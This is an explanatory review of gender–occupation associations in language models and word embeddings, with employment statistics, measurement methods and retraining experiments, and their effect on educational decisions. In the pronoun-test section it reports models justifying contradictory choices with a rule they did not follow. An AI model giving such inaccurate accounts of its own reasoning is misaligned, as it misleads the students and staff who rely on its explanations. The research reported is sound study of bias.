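# Gender and occupation associations in language models and their effect on automated educational decisions

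## Gendered occupations, learned associations and educational decisions

Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are computer programs that produce text by predicting which word comes next. They learn from very large collections of human writing, in which engineers are more often "he" and nurses more often "she". The models pick up this pattern along with grammar and facts. A *learned association* is a statistical link between two ideas that a model has picked up from the text it learned from.

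Such links matter in education because students, teachers and universities now ask these programs about people, such as which degree would suit a pupil, how good an essay is, or whether an applicant belongs on the shortlist. If the answer changes when "Emily" becomes "Jack", a pattern in old text has affected a young person's prospects. Researchers have reached conflicting answers about how often this happens, how large the effect is and whom it favours, partly because they measured different things. Most of them tested models from 2023 to early 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

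### How a model learns the link

A language model starts as a huge set of numbers, called parameters, with random values. During training, the program receives a passage from the *training corpus*, the text from which it learns, and computes a probability for every word that might come next. It then compares these probabilities with the word the writer used and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more likely. It repeats this process an enormous number of times.

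Suppose that, ignoring other continuations, writers in the training corpus follow "The nurse picked up the chart because" with "she" 87% of the time and "he" 13% of the time. A model that gives "she" the probability *q* incurs a penalty of −log *q* when the next word is "she" and −log(1 − *q*) when it is "he". Its average penalty, −0.87 log *q* − 0.13 log(1 − *q*), is smallest when *q* is 0.87. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequencies in the text. Nobody wrote a rule linking nurses with women, so engineers have no such rule to delete.

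Few sentences occur a hundred times in any corpus. The model handles new ones using *representations*, which are lists of numbers that encode words, sentences or people. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The learned link between gender and occupation therefore extends to new sentences, and to people whose gender no one has stated. A first name, a pronoun or a grammatical ending can be a *gender cue*. A women's college on a CV is a *proxy*, a feature other than gender that is correlated with it, so a model can infer gender from it.

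However, word frequencies in the corpus can overstate or understate the share of men or women in an occupation, because old novels stay in circulation, writers give some occupations far more attention than others, and people write "male nurse" when the case strikes them as unusual. Developers also train a chatbot further after the word-prediction stage, using examples and ratings of good answers. This can change what the chatbot writes about men and women without necessarily removing its internal association between gender and occupation, which is one reason researchers measure associations in both a model's representations and its output.

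### Women's share of occupations and degrees

Women held 47% of US jobs in the third quarter of 2026, or 77.2 million out of 163.0 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker*. Few of the occupations that appear in tests of language models come close to that average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives these figures for 2025:

| Occupation | People employed | Women |
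|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | 3,528,000 | 87.3% |
| Elementary and middle school teachers | 3,511,000 | 79.2% |
| Lawyers | 1,146,000 | 42.9% |
| Civil engineers | 525,000 | 21.8% |
| Software developers | 2,254,000 | 20.3% |
| Mechanical engineers | 419,000 | 11.2% |

These figures average only eleven months because, as IWPR (2026), a research institute that studies women's work, notes, a government shutdown prevented the October count. They are therefore not strictly comparable with those of other years, but the gaps in the table are far too wide for that to matter here.

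The share of women in an occupation depends on how narrowly the occupation is defined. Women make up 97.1% of preschool and kindergarten teachers but 56.5% of secondary school teachers, so a test that uses only the word "teacher" has no single correct figure for comparison.

Degree courses show a similar gender imbalance. Women earned 25.6% of US engineering bachelor's degrees in 2024, though just over half of those in environmental engineering, according to Women in Academia Report's *Women Earned One Quarter of All Engineering Degrees Awarded in 2024* (2026). The National Girls Collaborative Project's *STEM Statistics* gives the share for computer science as 23% in 2023. The National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026) reports that men earn at least 72% of engineering degrees and 66% of computing degrees at every level from the two-year associate's degree to the doctorate,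 while women are the majority in the health professions.

The pattern in Britain is much the same. Women accounted for 57% of all degrees in 2024/25, but 27.9% in computing and 23.2% in engineering and technology, according to WISE's *Higher Education Statistics*. HEPI's *Subject choice shapes gender balance across UK universities* reports that the share of women in nursing, midwifery and related subjects often exceeds 80% or even 90%.

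Women are about a quarter of new US engineering graduates but 19.3% of people working in architecture and engineering occupations. Even a model that matched the current workforce exactly would understate women's share of new engineering graduates.

### Description, exaggeration and guesswork

A learned association can be accurate. About four in five American software developers are men. If a model writes a hundred short stories about developers and the developer is a man in eighty of them, it has matched the gender ratio of that workforce.

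A language model can also exaggerate the gender imbalance in an occupation simply because of how it generates text. The model computes a probability for each possible next word but has to output only one. If it is set to always choose the likeliest word, a probability of 0.80 for "he" produces "he" in every story. Drawing words at random in proportion to their probabilities avoids this distortion, although the probabilities themselves may be more skewed than the workforce.

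Or it can be a guess about one person, such as that a pupil would be better suited to nursing than engineering because she is a girl. Even a perfectly accurate description misleads here. The simplest reason is that the 87.3% in the table is the share of nurses who are women, while someone advising a girl would need the share of women who are nurses. About 3.1 million of some 76.5 million working women were registered nurses in 2025, or 4%, compared with about 0.5% of working men. A working woman is therefore roughly eight times as likely as a working man to be a registered nurse, but 96% of working women do something else. The same figures imply that there are about 448,000 male nurses and 458,000 female software developers, so the minority in each occupation is not small.

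The median registered nurse is 42 and chose the occupation under the expectations and advice of an earlier time, whereas a sixteen-year-old is choosing now. Her marks, her interests and what she has told the adviser she wants are also better evidence than her gender of which occupation would suit her.

Taking gender into account can make a forecast more accurate on average, and for some purposes that is a good reason to use it. A health ministry estimating how many men will apply for nursing places next year should look at how many applied last year. But a student seeking advice wants to know what would be good for her to do, and past enrolment only records what people like her did. Advice also affects the numbers it relies on. If advisers steer girls away from engineering because few engineers are women, they help keep the number of women in the profession low.

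### Which educational decisions are at issue

The research covers five kinds of decision: advice on subjects and careers, course placement and counselling, marking and feedback, recommendation letters, and admission. The machine's role in them varies considerably.

Marking is the clearest example of an automated educational decision, because an essay-scoring program can set a mark that no teacher looks at. Placement can also be automated, as when a school puts every pupil above a certain predicted score in advanced mathematics and everyone else in the ordinary class. The prediction may come from a language model or from an older kind of statistical system trained on the records of earlier pupils. Such a statistical system can reproduce the habits of the teachers who placed those pupils.

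More often, people use a model's output as advice. A student asks a chatbot what to study and then decides for herself, a counsellor reads a suggested course plan before meeting a pupil, or an admissions officer starts from a ranking or a summary of each file. This advice can in effect become the decision. If a committee reads only the 300 top-ranked files, it rejects every other applicant on the basis of the ranking alone.

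In recommendation letters, a language model usually only supplies text. A teacher asks for a draft, edits it and signs it, and the reader at the university may not know that the adjectives came from a model. A model could still do harm by describing boys in *agentic* language (words about achievement and independence) and girls in *communal* language (words about warmth and cooperation). Written feedback on a pupil's work is partly similar, since a teacher can pass on a model's comments but set the mark alone.

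Research has not covered these uses evenly. In *Artificial intelligence applications supporting women's career development*, Portell-Fonolla, El Fassi and colleagues (2026) screened 702 records and found only 13 empirical studies, published between 2018 and 2025, that met their criteria. Most concerned systems for recruitment, evaluation or exposure. Fewer looked at support for individuals, and hardly any followed women long enough to observe lasting effects on their careers. One US study taught a course on AI to 24 high school students and reported more confidence and engagement with computing. This is encouraging but gives little evidence of what those students went on to study. The review covered only tools with a bearing on women's careers, so its findings do not describe the research on marking or admission.

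### What studies mean by bias

Researchers use the word "bias" for at least three different findings.

Many researchers call a system gender-biased if its output changes when only the gender cue changes. They test for this with an *audit*, in which they give the system pairs of inputs that are identical except for a cue such as the first name, and compare the outputs. They can summarise the results in two ways. The *average gap* is the difference between men and women across all subjects or occupations. The *stereotype-congruent gap* is a difference that favours each gender in the fields where it is already the majority. Suppose a system rates girls five points above identical boys for nursing and five points below them for engineering. The average gap is zero, even though the system steers girls towards nursing and boys towards engineering.

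Others mean that a system makes more mistakes about one group than about the other. A common measure is the *true positive rate*, the share of people belonging to a category whom the system correctly places in it. To calculate it, researchers need to know who belonged, which in education often means waiting to see who passes.

Under the remaining meaning, researchers measure bias as the difference between the share of women in a model's output and the share in official workforce statistics.

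An invented example shows how these can conflict. Maya wants to join an advanced engineering course. In her district, 100 boys and 40 girls would pass it. A program selects 80 of those boys, 24 of those girls and, to keep the arithmetic simple, nobody who would fail. Maya is one of the 16 capable girls it rejects. The program does not use names or gender, but it gives a lot of weight to membership of the robotics club, which few girls join.

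Different checks of the same decisions can lead to different conclusions about bias. An auditor who changes "Maya" to "Max" and leaves the rest of the file alone sees the same rejection and concludes that there is no bias. A researcher who compares error rates finds a true positive rate of 80% for boys and 60% for girls, and concludes that there is bias. Someone who compares the selections with workforce data sees that girls are 24 of the 104 students selected, or 23%, close to women's 21.8% share of civil engineers, and finds nothing wrong.

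If the district lowers the threshold for girls until 32 of the 40 get in, including Maya, the true positive rate is 80% for both groups and the error-rate researcher is satisfied. But Max, who has the same file as Maya, is still rejected, so the auditor now reports bias. Girls make up 29% of the class, so the workforce comparison now shows a departure too. All three conclusions have reversed, and each is correct by its own definition. If robotics club membership was a poor predictor of who would pass, the district might have done better to drop it from the score, which could have helped Maya without considering her gender.

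Agreement with the workforce is the weakest of these standards for decisions about students, because such decisions help shape the make-up of the workforce. It is still useful for telling an exaggerated association from an accurate one. Changed-cue audits and error rates both give evidence of how a system treats actual students, and a system can pass either while failing the other.

Most studies test only two genders, comparing "he" with "she" or typically male names with typically female ones. Official statistics have the same limit. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Bachelor's, master's, and doctor's degrees conferred by postsecondary institutions* (2022) counts all 2,066,445 bachelor's degrees of 2020–21 as awarded to either males or females. Findings about men and women therefore cannot simply be extended to non-binary students, for whom there is often no audit or benchmark.

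## Measurements of gender and occupation in text and models

### Counting words that occur together

The simplest way to measure how strongly a text links an occupation with a gender is to count how often the two words appear close together. A program moves a window of, say, ten words along the text and records which words share it. Raw counts mislead, because common words turn up near everything. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words meet with how often they would meet by chance:

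PMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂ [ P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) × P(*y*)) ]

Here P(*x*, *y*) is the share of windows containing both words, and P(*x*) and P(*y*) are the shares containing each word. A score of zero means the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and each additional point means they appear together twice as often.

In a hypothetical text of 1,000,000 windows, "nurse" occurs in 1,000, "she" in 50,000 and "he" in 100,000. If words were distributed at random, about 50 of the "nurse" windows would also contain "she" and about 100 would contain "he". Instead, 150 contain "she" and 60 contain "he".

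| Pair | Expected by chance | Observed | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse, she | 50 | 150 | 3.0 | 1.58 |
| nurse, he | 100 | 60 | 0.6 | −0.74 |

The difference between the scores is 2.32, which is log₂ 5, so "nurse" is five times as likely to appear in a window with "she" as in one with "he". The raw counts differ only by a factor of 2.5 because "he" is twice as common in this text.

Counting ignores whom a pronoun refers to. *Sexist textbooks*, an automated analysis of 1,255 books from 34 countries, gives the example "he went to the doctor", which it counts as a link between men and doctors although the doctor could be a woman. Phrases like "male nurse" also distort counts. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) reports that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", while "female quarterback" is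 far more frequent than "male quarterback". Counting those phrases would make nursing seem more masculine than playing quarterback.

### Word vectors and the he–she axis

Word vectors, which represent single words, partly avoid this problem because they draw on all the contexts in which a word appears. In vectors trained on Google News, "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male", even though male nurses are often mentioned in print.

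The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Let "she" be (0.6, 0.8), "he" (−0.6, 0.8), "nurse" (0.28, 0.96) and "engineer" (−0.28, 0.96). All four have length 1, so the cosine for any pair is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. It is 0.94 for "nurse" and "she" and 0.60 for "nurse" and "he".

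We can place every occupation on one scale by subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she", which gives (1.2, 0), and scaling the result to length 1, which gives (1, 0). An occupation's *projection* on this he–she axis is the dot product of its vector with (1, 0), which is 0.28 for "nurse" and −0.28 for "engineer".

Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupation words onto an axis between "she" and "he", using the Google News vectors, which have 300 numbers per word. "Homemaker", "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian" were at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper", "protege" and "philosopher" were at the "he" end. The researchers then repeated the projection with vectors that a different algorithm, GloVe, had learned from web pages. The two rankings of occupations had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order, so the pattern did not depend on one algorithm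 or on news text. They also had ten American crowd workers judge whether each occupation was stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neutral. These judgements had a correlation of 0.51 with the projections, which suggests that the axis captures stereotypes people recognise, but also a good deal else.

Gender also affected the similarity between gender-neutral words. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and the researchers attributed 67% of its similarity with "softball" to gender. A sport mentioned on a student's application could similarly act as a proxy for gender.

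The paper is better known for its analogies, which are weaker evidence. The researchers searched for pairs of words that differ in the same direction as "she" and "he", and found "nurse" and "surgeon" as well as "queen" and "king". At least half of the ten raters saw a gender stereotype in 29 of the top 150 pairs. However, the search procedure contributed to this result. It scores pairs of reasonably similar words by the direction of the difference between them. Two identical words have no difference, so the search can never return "she is to doctor as he is to doctor", however neutral "doctor" may be. Programs that complete analogies like the one in the paper's title usually exclude the question's own words too, which rules out "computer programmer" as the answer for a woman. The 150 pairs were also the best matches among nearly 350 million possible pairs of the study's 26,377 words, so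 29 in 150 does not estimate how common stereotypes are in the vocabulary.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

A single pair of pronouns is a narrow basis for a measurement. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced a test that uses lists of words instead. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words with categories. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs two lists of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as typically female and typically male occupations, and two lists of attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as "she, woman, female" and "he, man, male". Each target word *w* gets a score:

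*s*(*w*) = (average cosine of *w* with the words in *A*) − (average cosine of *w* with the words in *B*)

The effect size then compares the two target lists:

*d* = [average *s* in *X* − average *s* in *Y*] / standard deviation of *s* over all the target words

Suppose "nurse" scores 0.3, "librarian" 0.1, "architect" −0.1 and "engineer" −0.3. The averages are 0.2 and −0.2, the standard deviation is 0.22, and *d* is 1.79, close to the maximum of 2. This is weak evidence despite the large effect size, because there are only six ways to divide four words into two lists of two, and one of the six gives a difference this large. Chance would therefore produce it one time in six. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) notes that a large effect size may be an artefact of how the vectors are distributed. To check for chance results, Caliskan and colleagues added a permutation test, which reshuffles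 the target words many times and reports how often a random division gives a difference at least as large as the real one.

Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe vectors learned from web text to reproduce a range of biases that psychologists had found in people. Some were harmless, such as a preference for flowers over insects. Male names were closer to words about careers and female names to words about family, and mathematics and science were closer to male words than the arts were. The researchers described some associations, including the link between gender and careers, as accurate reflections of the world.

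The result can depend heavily on the word lists. Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, repeated the career and family test with different vectors and much longer lists of career and family words, and got the same result with the original names. When they replaced those names with a much larger set from a baby-name website, the gap between male and female names nearly disappeared. The original names may have been unusually typical of their gender, or the larger set may have included many rare names with poor vectors. Either way, a score describes the chosen words, and applying it to "men" and "women" in general requires assuming that those words are representative.

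Some choices of occupation words also make a high score likely. *Gender bias, social bias, and representation*, a study of seventy years of Bollywood and Hollywood, takes its occupation lists from the two extremes of Bolukbasi and colleagues' he–she axis. Such lists suit comparisons between decades or countries, since the same words apply throughout, but they would exaggerate the average link between gender and work.

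### Comparisons with employment

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, used US census figures to test whether these associations match the workforce. They averaged the vectors of words for women, did the same for men, and scored each occupation by how much closer its vector was to one average than to the other. In the Google News vectors, women's share of an occupation in 2015 accounted for 46% of the variation in this score, a correlation of about 0.68. Occupations with roughly equal numbers of men and women showed no measurable tilt toward either gender.

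They then used separate sets of vectors for each decade of the twentieth century, which other researchers had trained on books and other historical American texts. The scores tracked women's share of occupations in every decade from 1910 to 1990, and a given score corresponded to about the same share throughout. A score of −0.05, for example, corresponded to a workforce that was roughly 12% female. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average score moved towards zero as women entered more occupations, which means the link between gender and occupation in the text weakened.

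However, for occupations with both kinds of data, crowd workers' ratings of stereotypes accounted for 66% of the variation in the scores, while employment accounted for 41%. When Garg and colleagues put both into one regression, employment no longer added anything significant. The raters were Americans working online in the 2010s and may have learned their stereotypes from similar texts, but the result still suggests that the vectors reflect what people believe about an occupation more closely than who works in it.

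Sutton and colleagues studied 62 British occupations with one-word names, using word vectors trained on Wikipedia and news agency reports. The gender associations of these names had a correlation of 0.57 with men's and women's actual shares of the jobs, though a later passage of the same paper gives 53%. Their list of the most male occupations includes "secretary" as well as "engineer" and "surveyor". These vectors give each word one list of numbers for all its meanings, and "secretary" presumably ranks as male because news reports often mention foreign secretaries and secretaries of state.

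### Pronoun tests

A modern language model computes a new representation of a word in each sentence, so "secretary" can have different representations when it means an office worker and when it means a cabinet minister. Researchers therefore began to test models on whole sentences, often by checking which person a model links a pronoun to.

The best-known collection, WinoBias, dates from 2018 and has 3,160 sentences. One is "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients". Readers can infer from general knowledge that the pronoun refers to the physician, whether it is "she" or "he". In other sentences, grammar determines whom the pronoun refers to. Researchers compare a model's errors when the correct answer fits the gender stereotype with its errors when it does not. In 2018, Rudinger and colleagues also published Winogender, which works similarly.

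*Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) describes an informal test of two OpenAI models by Kapoor and Narayanan, which used sentences from WinoBias. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 34% of the questions that went against the stereotype and 12% of those that fitted it, while GPT-4 was wrong on 26% and 8%. The gap between the two error rates fell from 22 percentage points to 18, but their ratio rose from 2.8 to 3.2, so whether GPT-4 was an improvement depends on which measure is used. Both models had probably seen the WinoBias sentences in training, since the collection is public.

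Kotek and colleagues therefore wrote 15 new sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either a stereotypically male or a stereotypically female occupation, such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late for the morning shift". They swapped the positions of the occupations and changed "she" to "he", which made 60 versions, and gave each version three times to four models released in 2023. This design helps distinguish gender stereotypes from other reasons for a model's choice. For example, a model that always chose the nurse, perhaps because junior staff more often have to explain their lateness, would give the same answer for "he" and "she".

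With "she", the models were on average 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation, and with "he", 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one. Their answers mentioned the pronoun's ambiguity only 5% of the time, although three of the four models mostly acknowledged it when the researchers asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person. Their explanations were unreliable. In sentences that differed only in the pronoun, one model chose the professor for "he" and the teaching assistant for "she", and justified both choices with the rule that the pronoun refers to the closest noun.

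The models' choices also followed people's ratings of occupations more closely than they did employment figures, as in Garg and colleagues' study. For "he", the rank correlations were 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with employment. For "she", they were nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.46.

Sentences like these differ greatly from a real conversation about a student. When Kotek and colleagues added names, as in "John, the nurse, phoned Mary, the doctor", the models matched the pronoun to the right person 97% to 99% of the time, even when this went against the stereotype. The association had affected the models' answers when the sentence didn't make clear whom the pronoun referred to. It could likewise have more effect when a student asks only a short question, such as "What should I study?", than when she describes her marks and interests.

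### Questions without an answer

Another approach is to ask a question that the text cannot answer, so that any preference must come from the model. Li, Khot and colleagues (2020), in *UNQOVERing Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions*, used short passages such as "John got off the flight to visit Mary", followed by "Who was a senator?". They found that a model's preference could come from sources unrelated to gender. In one example of this, the passage states only that Gerald and Jennifer live in the same city, and the numbers are the scores a model gave each name.

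| Question | First name in passage | Gerald | Jennifer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was a hunter? | Gerald | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Who was a hunter? | Jennifer | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Who can never be a hunter? | Gerald | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Who can never be a hunter? | Jennifer | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The model links hunting with Gerald, although a test using only the name order and wording in the top row would link it with Jennifer. The model tends to give the second name a higher score, and it often scores Jennifer higher even when the question is negated. To remove both effects, the researchers average each person's scores over the two name orders and subtract the average for the negated question. Gerald gets (0.26 + 0.54)/2 − (0.35 + 0.12)/2, or about 0.16, and Jennifer gets −0.15.

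Li and colleagues examined five models from the BERT and RoBERTa families, using 70 names for each gender and 70 occupations. After training on one set of reading questions, all five linked "nurse", "model" and "dancer" with female names more than they did most other occupations. Larger models tended to have stronger associations. The smallest, DistilBERT, favored male names for every occupation, but did so least for mostly the same occupations that other models linked with women. Its overall preference for male names was therefore separate from how it ranked occupations by gender, a distinction that matters much more in newer models.

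### Newer models: more women, much the same order

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.2, to write the opening of a story about a person in a given occupation, rather than testing them with artificial puzzles. They collected 75 stories per occupation from each model, covering 106 occupations, and inferred each main character's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. Every model wrote about women more often than women's share of the US workforce would predict.

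Yet women still tended to be most common in stories about the occupations that people consider most feminine. The researchers measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of occupations in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. For all ten models, the stories' ranking matched people's ratings (τ of 0.46 to 0.74) more closely than employment figures (0.34 to 0.66). This may be partly because the ratings distinguish between "writer" and "author" while the employment figures combine them.

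Chen and colleagues suspected that the surplus of women came from the further training that turns a word predictor into a chatbot. Their evidence was GPT-2 XL, a model from before such training was common, which wrote about men in 82% of its stories. But GPT-2 XL is also much smaller than GPT-4o and learned from different text. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) made a better comparison by testing one model, OLMo 3 7B, before and after each of three stages of further training. The model wrote short narratives about people in 15 occupations without being told their gender.

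Compared with the original word predictor, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after the first stage of further training, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise the share of women among a model's engineers from 20% to 44%, for example, or among its carpenters from 2% to 6%. This supports part of Chen and colleagues' explanation. However, before the further training, the model already overrepresented women relative to their share of the workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations in a preliminary check, and the later stages increased this overrepresentation.

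Occupations still differed widely, with the odds of a female character more than a thousand times higher for a nurse than for a carpenter. "Secretary", which was associated with men in the British study of word vectors, was the occupation most associated with women here, as expected when the model is writing about a person in an office. Gadhia and colleagues' regression applies one multiplier to every occupation, so it cannot by itself show that the order of occupations stayed the same. The narratives are better evidence, because male-dominated occupations remained the least likely to have female characters in them. The study covers one fairly small model, in English.

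Other recent measurements show familiar patterns, with some exceptions. In *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026), Apertus-8B-Base completes a sentence about what a new graduate wants to become. After female names, "nurse" and "teacher" are among the likeliest continuations. After male names, a likely continuation is "professional", often followed by a sport. But "lawyer" is associated more with the female names, by 60% to 40%. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B showed less bias on WinoBias when it reasoned step by step. Its stereotypes still had the same direction across occupations, and their correlation with those of the unprompted model was at least 0.97.

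Not all recent models favour women overall. When choosing between the Chinese words for "he" and "she" in workplace sentences, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 chose "she" less often than women's share of those occupations in the Chinese census would predict. This test differs from the English story tests in language, models and task, so the reason for the different results is unclear.

On this evidence, the old tendency to make most characters men has reversed in English stories, but the association between particular occupations and genders has persisted. This association has also become easier to miss, because a test that reports only the overall share of women would show GPT-4o as biased towards women, without showing that its nurses are still more often women than its carpenters are. None of these measurements covers the strongest commercial models of late 2026, in which the association may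 be weaker.

### Why a score does not describe a decision

Association scores such as PMI and cosine similarity are symmetric, so they cannot distinguish the share of nurses who are women from the share of women who are nurses. In the worked example at the start, 15% of the windows with "nurse" also contain "she", three times the 5% expected by chance. Only 0.3% of the windows with "she" contain "nurse", but that is also three times the 0.1% expected by chance, so the PMI is 1.58 in both directions.

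A decision also depends on factors these tests leave out, such as the student's marks, the wording of the request and the threshold for offering a place. Two models with the same score for "engineer" could treat a girl's application differently if one relied on her mathematics results and the other on her name. A model could also write many stories about female engineers and still recommend engineering more often to boys. Detecting such differences requires an audit or a comparison of error rates, and whether association scores predict the results must also be measured.

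## Experiments on training data and on the inside of models

Researchers change the training text and train the model again to find out what it would have learned from different text, which a correlation between a corpus and a model cannot show. They also change a number inside a trained model and check whether its output changes.

### Removing documents

The simplest experiment is to delete one document, retrain the model from scratch and measure how much the association score changes. Repeating this for every article in a newspaper archive would take far too much computing. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) approximated the effect without retraining for GloVe, which learns its word vectors from a table of how often each pair of words occurs close together. Deleting an article subtracts its counts from that table. The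 researchers estimated how this would shift the vectors of the words in a WEAT, holding the rest of the model fixed. The article's contribution is the original score minus the estimated new one.

They applied this to twenty years of the New York Times and to Wikipedia's Simple English edition, using a WEAT that measures whether science words are closer to male words than arts words are. To check the estimates, they removed sets of articles and retrained several times, because scores vary between training runs. The estimates accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in the actual scores. Of 40 sets chosen for their predicted effect, 38 changed the score significantly, compared with 2 of 36 sets chosen at random.

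Removing ten Wikipedia articles cut the score by 40%. Removing ten chosen by a simpler method based on co-occurrence counts cut it by only 4%. Removing 0.07% of the New York Times articles reversed the association. Most of the influential articles were unsurprising, such as obituaries of male scientists, which strengthened the link between men and science, and a report on the glass ceiling in astronomy, which weakened it. But some contained only synonyms of the test's science or arts words, so text can affect a word's vector without mentioning the word.

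The experiment shows which documents cause a particular score, but the wider link between men and science probably comes from much more of the newspaper than the influential 0.07%. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists. A rare word's vector depends on few sentences, so deleting a handful of articles can change it a lot and shift the average for the whole list. The shortcut also relies on the simple structure of GloVe, so it cannot be applied directly to a chatbot.

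### Retraining on altered text

Researchers can also keep every document and change only the pronouns. For this they need the model's training text, the order in which the model received it, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a family of models with all three. Starting from a checkpoint, they repeated the last 7% of training for four of these models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the same text in the same order but changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones.

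All four retrained models chose the stereotyped pronoun less often on WinoBias than the originals did, and the largest came to choose the opposite pronoun more often than the stereotyped one. Since only the pronouns in the training data differed, they must have caused the change. However, the swap replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones and not the reverse, so it may have made "she" more likely for all occupations as well as weakening the links between particular occupations and genders.

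In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) changed the training data of OLMo 2 more selectively, testing the 1-billion and 7-billion parameter versions. They first found WinoBias sentences that the model got right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it did not. They then altered pronouns only in documents that mentioned the occupations in those sentences. In one run they changed "he" to "she" for male-dominated occupations, and in another "she" to "he" for female-dominated ones. Both changes reduced the bias in both model sizes, compared with models retrained on the original text.

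This is good evidence that pronouns in documents about an occupation help cause the association, though the researchers do not regard them as the only cause. Their parallel experiment on facts suggests why. When they replaced recent training documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", models learned fewer of those facts, but their accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if they had always given the most common answer. The models may have learned the remaining facts from earlier documents or indirect connections.

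Both experiments altered only part of the training, and neither tested a finished chatbot. Larger models learn by the same word-prediction process, so altered pronouns would probably push them in the same direction, but the size of the effect is hard to predict. The larger Pythia models were more biased and changed more on CrowS-Pairs, another stereotype test, whereas on WinoBias this was true of the smaller OLMo 2 model.

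### When a model exaggerates its corpus

Retraining a large model is expensive, so some researchers instead count words in a published corpus and compare the counts with the output of a model trained on it. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) does this for 220 occupations, using Dolma, the training corpus of the first OLMo 7B. The researchers sampled up to 100,000 documents per occupation and counted gendered words in the sentences that mentioned it. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The researchers then collected more than 3 million responses from the base model (the original word predictor) and from two versions with further training.

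The table shows how far the gender balance was from an even split, on average across occupations. A distance of 25 points means a 75% to 25% split, with either gender in the majority.

| Text | All occupations | Architecture and engineering | Healthcare support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | 25 | 31 | 1 |
| Base model | 35 | 38 | 2 |
| After training on example answers | 21 | 1 | 25 |
| After further training on preferred answers | 25 | 20 | 37 |

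The base model's output was more skewed than its corpus, which researchers call *amplification*. One possible cause is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours likely words. At temperature 1, the model draws words in proportion to their probabilities. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If a model has learned from its corpus to continue a sentence about an engineer with "he" 80% of the time and "she" 20%, squaring gives 0.64 and 0.04, and rescaling makes "he" appear about 94% of the time.

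Amplification can also occur when a model must give one answer without enough information. Suppose it must predict the gender of 100 engineers, 80 of them men, from short descriptions. If the descriptions give no clue, it makes the fewest mistakes by answering "man" every time. If half of the men's descriptions and half of the women's reveal gender, it correctly identifies 40 men and 10 women and answers "man" for the other 50, so its output is 90% male. The output matches the true 80% only when every description reveals gender.

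Temperature cannot fully explain the OLMo result, because Thaler and colleagues found amplification at every setting they tried, including temperature 1. Their scoring may have contributed to the amplification. They counted gendered words sentence by sentence in the corpus, but they classified each of the model's responses as a whole and discarded any that contained both male and female words. If every response had two gendered words, each independently male 80% of the time, 64% of responses would be all male and 4% all female. After the mixed responses were discarded, 94% of those left would count as male. Gendered words in one response usually refer to the same person, so the real distortion would be smaller.

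Their formula for amplification averages, over all occupations, the share of female texts in the model's output minus the share in the corpus. Like the average gap in an audit, this average can be zero even when the stereotypes about nurses and engineers both grew stronger.

### How the association forms

*The Birth of Bias* (Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022) followed a small language model throughout its training. The model was an LSTM, an older design than the one behind today's chatbots, and made 40 passes through about 90 million words of Wikipedia. The researchers trained three copies from different random starting values. At each checkpoint, they tested how well a simple classifier could separate the male words from the female words in 82 pairs, such as "son" and "daughter", using only the model's word vectors.

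The classifier's accuracy reached about 85% after one pass and 93% after three. At first, information about gender was spread over many of the numbers in each vector. About 30% of the way through the first pass, it began to concentrate gradually in one position, which the researchers call the gender unit. After about four passes, a classifier using only the number in that position was correct about 90% of the time. The gender unit mainly marked words as female, while information marking words as male stayed spread over the rest of the vector.

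Occupation words then developed gender associations too. "Nurse" became associated with women earlier than "receptionist", perhaps because it occurred 783 times in the text and "receptionist" only 66 times. Early in training, a word's frequency was the best predictor of how gendered its vector was. Later, the vectors' gender associations began to correlate with the gender make-up of the workforce, at about 0.4.

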